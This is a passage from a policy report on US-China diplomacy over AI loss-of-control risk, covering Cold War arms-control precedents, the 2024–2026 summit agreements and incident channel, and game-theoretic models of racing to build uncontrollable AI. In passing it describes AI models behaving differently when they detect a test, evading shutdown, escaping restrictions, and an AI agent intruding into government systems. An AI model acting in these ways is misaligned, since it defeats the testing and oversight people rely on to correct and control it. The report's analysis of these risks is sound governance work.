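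The day after the conference ended, President Eisenhower offered to negotiate a test ban and suspend American tests for a year. Negotiations opened in October, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union soon stopped testing for almost three years. Political pressure for a ban was already strong, but the experts had removed a major objection, which was that nobody could tell whether the other side was cheating.

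The agreement on detection broke down within months. New American underground tests produced weaker seismic signals than the experts had expected, and in January 1959 the United States told the Soviet side that the detection network would work less well than the experts had thought. Soviet officials suspected a retreat and at first refused to reopen the findings. When experts met again late that year, they could not agree. The original conference had also left open how many inspections each country would allow, and governments argued about this for years. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

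Experts on AI would have a harder job. Unlike a seismic wave, an AI model may behave differently when it detects a test. Companies also own most of the data on frontier models, whereas governments owned most of the data on nuclear explosions. At the Brookings event, James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a framework for AI at this stage, partly because the necessary data did not exist.

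The 1958 experts gave governments one set of numbers but no agreed way to revise them. Evidence about AI changes faster than seismology did, so any technical standard for AI would need a fixed timetable for review. Otherwise, one side could easily mistake an honest correction for bad faith.

### Pugwash and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Pugwash conferences are the closest precedent for the AI dialogues. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, and kept meeting without formally representing their governments. In the 1960s American participants argued that defences against nuclear missiles would make both the United States and the Soviet Union less safe, because each would build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. Jack Ruina, who had recently run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann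 made this case at a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964.

Many Soviet participants found it strange to object to a defensive weapon. So did their prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected American leaders' case against missile defences in 1967. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two missile defence sites. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that these contacts helped change Soviet thinking. Soviet scientists heard the case repeatedly from people they respected, and some could take it to senior officials.

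Pugwash was one of several causes. The Soviet defence system around Moscow had technical problems, and missile defence was very expensive for both countries. In 1969 the US Senate narrowly approved an American system, which Soviet negotiators could then seek to limit through a treaty. The scientists probably helped Soviet leaders see a treaty as in their interest, but they could not have produced one without these other pressures.

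The treaty did not stop the arms race. Both countries went on fitting several warheads to each missile, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

AI scientists face a less favourable situation. Missile defence cost governments money and might not have worked, so giving it up was fairly attractive. Frontier AI is commercially valuable, and a model that is hard to control may also be very useful. The treaty also came eight years after the meeting in India, and AI could change beyond recognition in that time. But both sides have already said publicly that loss of control is a danger, whereas the Americans at Pugwash first had to persuade their Soviet colleagues that there was a problem.

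### Have governments adopted the experts' words?

The clearest textual link is a phrase that appears in two statements from 2024. In March, the scientists in Beijing proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval". In May, ministers in Seoul used the same phrase when they warned about AI systems that replicate themselves. The overlap suggests influence but does not prove it, because AI companies and evaluators were already discussing self-copying models. China did not sign the Seoul statement, although Chinese scientists had helped write the Beijing one.

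The EU's code of practice treats loss of control as a risk that companies must assess. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares the code's definition with the one in the *International AI Safety Report*. The code concerns people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", while the report describes systems outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The main link between the two documents is probably Bengio, who worked on both. He had more direct influence as a drafter of the code because its signatories have to act on it.

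*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that California's SB 53 also covers loss of control, following an earlier expert report to the state. Rishi Bommasani, the first-named author of that report, was also in the writing group for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Experts affected legislation in California, but the state had asked for their advice, and no foreign scientists had to persuade it.

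There is weaker evidence that the assessments affect the agenda. Tanner and colleagues record that participants at a Forum for Cooperation on AI meeting in July 2026 thought discussions in different international forums were converging, partly because of the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel's report. The participants follow these forums closely, but this was their impression, and people who attend such meetings may overestimate how much expert reports matter.

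The declaration from India's AI summit in February 2026 did not mention loss of control, even though India's technology minister had written a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* praising thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the British government had planned to showcase the report at the event. The report gave governments evidence on the subject but no particular decision to make. The 1958 experts had more effect because two governments had asked them a specific question and were ready to negotiate if the answer was favourable. Governments could do the same for AI by asking a joint group, for example, whether an outside tester can reliably confirm that a model will shut down when instructed to.

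## What have the United States and China agreed about advanced AI?

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had agreed in writing to hold a dialogue on AI, to set up a channel for AI incidents, and to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had agreed to limit what its companies may build. The source for the broadest reported commitment, on military uses of AI, is an American official's television interview.

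| Date | Meeting | Outcome on AI | How the governments recorded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | An exchange of views | Separate accounts |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both published it |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | A plan for new AI talks | Only China announced it as a formal outcome |
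| September 2026 | Senior economic officials in New York | First AI talks within the trade negotiations | Both described the talks publicly |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | An AI dialogue and an incident channel | Both published texts, with small differences |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Humans involved in military decisions, according to the US | No written text |

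### Geneva and Lima

The two governments held their first meeting dedicated to AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent officials from the National Security Council and the State Department, and China sent officials from the foreign ministry department that deals with North America. The Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese protested against American technology restrictions. The two governments issued no joint statement.

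No second round followed. Asia Society's explanation is that the wrong people ran the channel. A simpler one is that the American administration changed in January 2025. The dates give some support to both. Eight months passed between the Geneva talks and the inauguration without another meeting, so the channel was already weak. The State Department post whose holder had helped lead the talks then disappeared in the transition, so nobody in Washington had the job of reviving them.

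In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026 Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The United States gave up little by agreeing, because a 2022 review of American nuclear policy had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" and American officials had been urging China to make the same promise. Under the Lima statement, an AI system could still analyse the radar data that persuades a president to launch, and neither country can check how the other's command system works.

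### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China announced new AI talks as a formal outcome of the visit, but by July the United States had issued no matching statement. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the summit with creating a more pragmatic framework for dialogue on AI. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of American-based specialists from Stanford's DigiChina, was less sure and described the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

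The two sides disagreed about who had wanted the talks. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand in AI. Such claims are mostly for a domestic audience, but they can make compromise harder if each government has told its public that the other asked for the talks.

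The talks eventually took place within trade negotiations. A few days before Xi's state visit in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York for an eighth round of trade consultations and also led a discussion of AI. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The earlier Geneva talks didn't count because different ministries had run them. Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

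In public, Trump sounded much less interested. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, just before meeting Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, meaning the Justice Department. Within hours Xi stood beside him at the White House and called for the development of AI to be "always under human control". In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) sees a gap between the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy.

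The two positions differ but can be reconciled. Trump objected to global control of AI, and a deal with one rival gives no power to an international body. On 28 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China would continue its dialogue with the United States but wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

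### Two versions of the September agreement

The White House published the American text, a fact sheet titled *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China's State Council published its version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages on AI, which are nearly identical and only three sentences each.

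| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Has it begun? | The countries "established" it | The sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

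The two dates are compatible, although a meeting in October would have fit only the American version. The names are more confusing. Trump, who dislikes the word AI, coined "super intelligence" to replace it, but most researchers use superintelligence to mean AI far beyond human ability, which does not yet exist. Readers who know only that meaning could think the fact sheet is just about future AI, when it also covers today's chatbots.

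The White House said the two sides agreed to use Trump's term "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout and does not mention the new term. After the November summit, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into a specific definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). It is unclear whether he meant AI in general or systems that could outthink everyone.

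Neither text mentions loss of control, testing or any limits. The phrase "risks and benefits" is broad enough to cover all three, but a delegation could also spend a whole session on the benefits.

### What Bessent said the dialogue would cover

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest public account of the agenda. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, he expected the two countries to share their best methods of testing advanced models ahead of launch, and of making sure that human judgment stays "firmly in command". He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and warned against illusions about their differences.

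Exchanging test methods is a sensible first step because neither country has to give up a model. Bessent's officials could hardly give China the classified American test of AI hacking ability, but they could more easily share methods for checking whether a model stops when told to, because each government would want the other's models to pass. Matt Sheehan proposed something similar at the Brookings event in October.

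Bessent described only what he expected to happen. China has not published its own agenda, so it is unclear whether Chinese officials agree to discuss pre-release testing in the talks.

### Shenzhen and military AI

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The two governments also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, rather than one specific to AI.

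BigGo Finance reported that the US and Chinese leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but nobody has published a list of them. At the same talks, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

Bessent went further the next day on the television channel CNBC, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two narrower versions of the promise from the same interview. He said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" and that no major military operation should start without a human involved.

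These would have quite different effects. Warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. A rule covering "any military decisions" would seem to forbid this, so the leaders probably did not mean it literally. A rule about starting major operations would allow the guns, but it would also allow a swarm of drones to choose its own targets once a general had ordered the attack. "Involved" is also vague, because a person with ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but may not control it.

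No written statement from either government after the summit includes the understanding, and Xinhua's account does not mention military AI. Bessent was on the trip and had no obvious reason to invent a promise that Chinese officials could deny, so the leaders probably discussed it. The Lima statement is much stronger evidence of agreement, though, because both governments published the same commitment. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted nine days after the summit that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

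### Did the November exchange happen?

It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place as a separate meeting. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported two days before the Shenzhen summit that the talks were still due. Bessent had said in his speech that the summit would "advance" the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Xinhua's account of the summit does not mention a session of the dialogue. Neither government appears to have published a list of participants, so it is also unknown whether anyone who tests AI models attended.

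A conversation between presidents can give officials permission to cooperate, but working sessions are still needed for technical tasks such as comparing methods for testing whether a model can escape its restrictions.

### What would the incident channel carry?

Journalists have compared the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, the direct link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. The two governments took until 1971 to sign an agreement on which nuclear accidents each had to report immediately to the other.

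The United States and China have the idea of a link but have published no rules for it. Berkowitz points out that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would give. American descriptions of which incidents would count have varied. In September Bessent proposed a system for incidents that affect national security, the fact sheet didn't include that condition, and in November he spoke of "serious" incidents.

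Cyberattacks show why the definition is important. Bessent complained on CNBC about "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. If criminals in a third country downloaded a Chinese open-weight model and used it to break into an American hospital, the United States might expect a warning or an explanation from China. China could reasonably answer that the model did what its user wanted, that no Chinese company was running it, and that Chinese officials had heard about the attack from the Americans.

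A government also has to know about an incident before it can report it on the channel. No federal law requires American companies to report an incident like the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, which OpenAI took almost three months to disclose to Australia. If OpenAI's agent had entered a Chinese government system instead, the White House might have been unable to report it to China for just as long. China's government could also miss incidents involving models that companies use only internally, because its registration rules exempt them.

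Three months would be dangerously long if China found the intruder first. Its security services would see an attack from American computers and might well assume an American agency was behind it. A quick message that a company had lost track of its AI agent could prevent retaliation, if China believed it. But the United States could send the same message to cover up a real spying operation, so the message would need technical evidence that Chinese experts could check, such as the agent's logs. Companies may be reluctant to hand those over.

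The two governments have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes noted in November. A call might also go unanswered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined the US defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart. The two militaries agreed in September 2026 to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. That might help, but neither government has explained which line officials should use if an AI agent breaks into a military network.

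### Mismatched counterparts

Bessent and He Lifeng, who lead the new talks, are fairly well matched. Both run economic policy and trade negotiations, and both have access to their presidents, but neither is in charge of AI at home. Treasury has not usually had a large role in AI policy, and Asia Society expects Bessent's small staff to be stretched. In China, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees technology policy, and Cai Qi, another senior leader, has influence over the internet regulator that clears AI services for release. He Lifeng would need both of them, or Xi, to support any promise about Chinese models.

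The mismatch is worse at lower levels. China's foreign ministry handles some AI questions through its arms control officials, whose natural counterparts are in the State Department's arms control bureau. Asia Society doubts that an arms control framework would work for the testing and release of commercial models, because so much money is at stake. If China sent arms control officials and the United States sent Treasury staff, the Chinese delegation would be prepared to discuss strategic stability and the American delegation to discuss markets.

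Technical staff would also have trouble finding counterparts in the other country. CAISI, the American testing body, is a government agency, while CnAISDA, its nearest Chinese equivalent, is a network of institutes. One of those institutes, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025, which would make its participation awkward. American officials have so far had little serious contact with China's AI safety researchers, even at summits that both attended.

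Suppose the Chinese delegation asks how an American company checks that its agents will stop when told to. Bessent's staff would have to refer the question to CAISI, which could ask the company but not compel an answer. An American question might go from He's office to an institute that can test models but has no authority over the companies that make them. If the delegations meet every few months, one such exchange could take half a year, and the companies might have replaced the models by then.

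Mutual suspicion would slow things further. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access to it. They have a point, since American and British testers also rely on access. But US officials can easily interpret a request for access as an attempt to obtain American technology, especially while the two countries are in dispute over chip exports and the copying of American models. Chinese officials may regard American AI companies as part of the US security apparatus because the companies work closely with their government.

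Asia Society thinks that building a workable process will take at least one to two years. It expects the talks to begin with the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to reach loss of control only in the most optimistic scenario. It made these predictions in July, before the Hugging Face attack became public and before Xi and Bessent had both spoken about keeping humans in charge. Loss of control may now come up sooner, but suitable officials are still in short supply.

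The choice of delegates would be one early sign. Asia Society is watching for whether the Chinese team includes Zeng Yi, a scientist who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. Someone from CAISI on the American team would be a similarly good sign.

### Progress or symbolism?

Kyle Chan of Brookings says that official talks signal Beijing's approval. If he is right, the dialogue could be useful even if the officials achieve little, because it protects the scientists and companies who do the technical work.

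In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials make the more self-interested argument that talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China presumably hopes to gain similar insight into the United States, so both governments have reason to keep attending but also to say as little as possible.

Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, is more doubtful. She told ABC News (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but both have also said they value AI for global competition. "That makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together," she said. Trump had told reporters earlier in September that "whoever wins with AI wins". A president who believes this has little reason to accept limits on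 American models, and the September agreement does not contain any.

Her argument is persuasive about limits but weaker about warnings, because a government can want to win the race and still not want its rival to mistake a runaway agent for an attack. Washington and Moscow, for example, set up their direct link while both were building more missiles. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) made a similarly modest claim, that the summit had produced working groups that could stop disputes from escalating.

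For now the channel is more symbolic than practical, because neither government has shown publicly that anyone is ready to send or answer a message. That would be easy to change. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where they could name a contact on each side, agree on a short list of incidents to report, and order a test message.

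## When is it in a country's interest not to build a system it cannot control?

A country gains no lasting advantage from building an AI system it cannot control. The system might help it win markets or even battles for a while, but once the system stops following instructions, that country is in as much danger as any other. So even a government that distrusts its rivals and cares only about its own citizens can have a reason not to build one.

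The choice is harder in practice because no government knows beforehand how a system will behave. Even an uncontrollable system might do as it is told, and then its builder gets everything it hoped for. Whether building it is worth the gamble depends on how much the country would gain if the system obeys, how much damage it would do if it doesn't, how likely each outcome is, and what the rival does.

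### An illustration with two states

The numbers here only illustrate the reasoning, since nobody has measured the real ones. Two states each choose whether to race to build such a system or to hold back. If both hold back, each scores 0. If one races alone and keeps control, it gains V = 10 and the other loses L = 10. With probability q, the lone racer loses control, and each state loses C = 90. If both race, neither gets ahead, and each loses K = 2 in wasted money and added tension. With probability r, one of them also loses control, and each state again loses 90. r is probably higher than q, because two hurried programmes can go wrong in more ways than a single programme can.

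Suppose first that the rival holds back. Racing alone is worth (1 − q)V − qC on average, and holding back is worth 0. Holding back is therefore at least as good when qC ≥ (1 − q)V, which rearranges to:

q ≥ V / (V + C)

With these numbers, the threshold is 10/100, or 10%. A state that estimates its chance of losing control at more than 10% has no reason to race against a rival that is holding back.

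If the rival races, a country's expected loss is 10 + 80q if it holds back and 2 + 88r if it joins the race. Holding back is better only if r is above (8 + 80q)/88, or about 27% when q is 20%. Three pairs of estimates for q and r lead to three different situations.

| Average result for a state | q = 5%, r = 8% | q = 20%, r = 25% | q = 20%, r = 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
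| It races alone | +5 | −10 | −10 |
| It holds back while the other races | −14 | −26 | −26 |
| Both race | −9 | −24 | −33 |
| Best reply to a rival that holds back | Race | Hold back | Hold back |
| Best reply to a rival that races | Race | Race | Hold back |

Under the lowest estimates, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and each loses 9, when each would have lost nothing if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back would not be enough because each side gains by breaking it, so an agreement would need threats or rewards large enough to make holding back the better choice.

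With q at 20% and r at 25%, each state does best to match the other. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Both states prefer mutual restraint and neither gains by cheating on it, but a state that expects its rival to race will race too. If the rival holds back, racing leaves a state 10 worse off than holding back would. If the rival races, holding back leaves it only 2 worse off than racing would. A state therefore does better to hold back even if it sees only a one-in-six chance that its rival will do the same.

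When r rises to 35%, a state does better to hold back even if its rival races, because a second racer would mostly add to the danger both states already face.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a blog post by a philosophy teacher, reaches the same 10% threshold for a catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good. If the catastrophe is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. The post points out that the threshold does not depend on how bad losing the race would be. Fear of losing makes a state worry more about what its rival is doing, but does not make racing attractive once the rival has stopped.

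The threshold also depends on how much a country gives up by not racing. An agreement that banned only uncontrollable systems would still let countries profit from controllable ones. If that halved the extra prize from racing, to 5, the threshold would drop from 10% to about 5%.

### How well does the result hold up?

Other published models lead to similar conclusions in different ways. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers two powers trying to build superintelligence. It assumes that a winner who raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and examines how bad the catastrophe must be for a pause to be in each side's interest.

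Their formulas give thresholds for a case in which the two powers are level, the winner takes everything, and the technology is fairly predictable. A mutual pause becomes stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Once it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each power should pause whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the outcome.

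When one power is ahead, the two have different incentives to pause. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both behaved alike. It has little to gain by cutting corners, so it is willing to pause if the other does. Cutting corners is the other power's best chance of catching up, so it will agree to pause only if it thinks catastrophe is at least 3.7 times as bad as victory is good. The leader might therefore propose a pause in good faith and the other power might reasonably refuse.

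The paper's result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is the 15% figure, which comes from surveys of researchers' opinions because there is no better source. The second, built into the equations, is that a power that pauses can still win, only more slowly and safely. This second assumption makes the result better evidence for careful development than for a permanent ban, even though the paper discusses a moratorium.

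Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, do not include the option of stopping. Writing for the research organisation RAND, they assume that one of two countries will certainly build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses only whether to accelerate at the expense of safety. If neither does, each has an even chance of being first, so a country that accelerates alone gains only an improvement in its odds, not the full value of coming first. Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%. Its average gain is 20% of the difference between 10 and 2, or 1.6. If the added danger from either country accelerating harms each of them by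 more than 1.6, they are in an assurance game.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives. Cooperation gets harder as AGI approaches if the prize for accelerating outweighs the danger, because the countries have less future benefit from cooperation to lose. It gets easier if the danger outweighs the prize. Waiting until AGI is closer therefore helps an agreement only if governments have become convinced of the danger by then.

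In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, Root (2026) adds risks that build up over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. For example, if each of five generations of AI carries a 5% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 23%. A government that judged each generation separately might accept the risk every time, but reject the whole programme if it had to decide once at the start.

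### Could expert talks change the odds that governments see?

Most disagreement about racing is about q and r, and rivals may estimate both differently. Suppose state A believes the figures in the table's middle column and state B believes those in the first column. B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it does best to race too, even though it expects to lose 24 on average.

Experts could help by persuading the rival to raise its estimate of q by a few percentage points. If the rival put q at 12% instead of 5%, it would no longer gain by racing against a restrained opponent. Joint tests of whether a model can evade a shutdown would provide direct evidence for this estimate. A test in which the rival's own scientists watched the system fail would be more persuasive than a foreign government's warning, because a state that wants its rival to stop has an obvious reason to exaggerate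 the danger.

Each side also needs to know that the other has seen the evidence. If two governments privately think q is 20% but each believes the other puts it at 5%, each will expect the other to race. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until countries have ways to coordinate based on "common knowledge of the global risks". Publishing a finding jointly can create this common knowledge in a way that briefing each government secretly cannot.

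Talks could also make governments less worried. If scientists found a dependable way to correct and shut down advanced systems, q would fall and racing would look more attractive. That would be a good reason to revise an agreement, since the systems would no longer be uncontrollable. At present, experts can offer evidence about particular failures but no measured value for q, so a government that wants to believe q is 5% can keep doing so.

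Sharing some information might do harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and can get ahead by skimping on safety, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. The model also includes "enmity", which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

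They found that more enmity between teams always increases the danger, and that adding teams usually does. More surprisingly, information about capabilities also increases it. The danger is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, because a team that knows it is behind, or only slightly ahead, has more reason to cut corners. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams, when differences in skill can matter as much as differences in safety.

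| Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 44% | 19% |

Real governments know something about their own capabilities, so the last two columns are more relevant. In those columns, openness helps when enmity is low and makes no difference when it is high. With other settings, openness between bitter rivals can be worse than secrecy. The payoffs in the earlier illustration correspond to an enmity of 0.2, because catastrophe is much worse than defeat in that example.

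Experts in these talks should share evidence of danger more freely than evidence of progress. The two are hard to separate, because a report that a model escaped its restrictions also shows how good the model is at hacking. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting METR's findings on how fast the company's research was going.

Even good talks may not restrain a state that trusts its own engineers. Such a state can accept that AI is dangerous in general and still put its own chance of losing control at 5%. If it also thinks its rival is careless, with a 30% chance of losing control, it has a further reason to race. In the illustration, it would lose 34 on average if it held back while the rival raced. If it joined the race, the more careful side might finish first. If that lowered the overall chance of losing control to 20%, the state would lose only about 20 on average.

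### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based the best-known argument for racing on this kind of confidence. In a 2024 essay, he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). He argued that if the United States were well ahead, it could use part of its lead to work on safety at the most dangerous stage, when AI was rapidly improving itself, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. A country level with its rival would risk falling behind if it slowed down when it most needed to.

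Aschenbrenner also thought that a treaty agreed beforehand would probably fail. He reasoned that a government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling a few months behind might leave it behind for good. Each side would be tempted to break out of the agreement and would know that the other was too.

Hunter Ash, another critic of AI treaties, contrasts superintelligent AI with nuclear weapons in a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. A country can build nuclear weapons and never use them, and its ability to retaliate deters an attack. But if a rival secretly builds a superintelligent system and keeps control of it, a country that held back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%.

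That figure is too high unless victory is about as good as catastrophe is bad. But Ash is right that the fear of being caught unprepared matters. If the loss from a rival's victory in the illustration were 50 instead of 10, the middle case would still be an assurance game, but a state would need to be about 77% sure that its rival would hold back, up from 17%. So the more a country fears domination, the more it will insist on being able to detect cheating.

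Other arguments for racing do not depend on winning. Safety researchers may need the most capable models to study and to help with their work, so slowing AI down could slow safety research too. Delay also postpones new medicines and economic growth. Some analysts think the period before AGI arrives could be the most dangerous, because nobody would be sure who was ahead. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects essays on whether that uncertain period or the race itself is the greater risk. One contributor, Sarah Kreps of Cornell, argues that moving faster could make relations between the powers more stable.

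Aschenbrenner makes the strongest of these arguments because he accepts that AI could escape control and still favours racing. His argument works only if the leader slows down when it matters. Competitive pressure would be greatest at that moment, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would choose safety over dominance. The argument also depends on China not attacking or sabotaging US data centres as the United States approaches a decisive advantage.

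A government's confidence in its own engineers is also a weak basis for building such a system. If several governments misjudge the danger in different directions, the one that underestimates it most is the most likely to race. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome for everyone.

### The case against racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes the fullest case that racing is against a country's own interests. It starts with the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind and revises them in three steps. Higher numbers are better, and only their order matters.

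| | Neither races | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first revision reflects the dangers of a race, and better engineering would remove only some of them. Even an AI that obeys its owner could help a small group seize power, or provoke a rival to attack before the AI was finished. Laws and diplomacy might prevent these outcomes, but they take time. Racing also undermines the safety research that advocates of racing rely on. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study or use each generation of models. And a test that finds a model unsafe achieves little if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

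The second revision concerns the prize, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would let one country dominate the rest. A country might need to be many generations ahead, and rivals could prevent that by stealing the model or attacking the data centre where it runs. An AI that improved itself very quickly might create a larger lead, but that is also when its owner would be most likely to lose control of it.

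The third revision turns the race into an assurance game, and it is the easiest to dispute. It counts the benefits of cooperation, including shared safety research and enforceable rules, in favor of mutual restraint, but two governments could fail to achieve these even if neither raced. Without this revision, racing alone and mutual restraint are equally good in the paper's table, and a small extra incentive to race alone would bring back the prisoner's dilemma. However, the paper sets aside the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than domination by a rival, which would strengthen its argument.

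Even in the final version, racing is the best reply to a rival that is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do in that case. They argue that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to race. This is persuasive while the rival is undecided, but it gives little guidance to a government that discovers a secret programme already under way.

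Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued earlier, in *The Manhattan Trap*, that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to. If superintelligence would give its owner decisive military power, and states care most about survival, then a rival has a strong reason to go to war to prevent a country from building it. The same assumption about its power raises the problem of control, since a system strong enough to defeat a great power could be strong enough to defeat its owner.

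These arguments come from a fairly small group of researchers. Dung is an author of *Against racing to AGI* and of the papers by Rendall and colleagues and by Roussel and colleagues, so agreement among the three papers should not count as three independent findings. Abraham and colleagues at RAND are a useful check, because they set out to build a neutral model and found that either kind of game is possible.

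### What the United States has at stake

The American government's 2025 AI plan called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the AI race, and President Trump has said much the same. In the illustration, this amounts to believing that V is very large, that q is small, or both.

But the United States also stands to gain from restraint. It leads in computing power and private investment, so a pause by both sides would preserve its lead. Because American companies build many of the leading models, an early loss of control could easily begin on American computers, as the Hugging Face attack did. The Center for American Progress argues that keeping AI under control now depends less on chips, energy or capital than on time, which the two countries could create together. A country that is behind cannot create it by slowing down alone.

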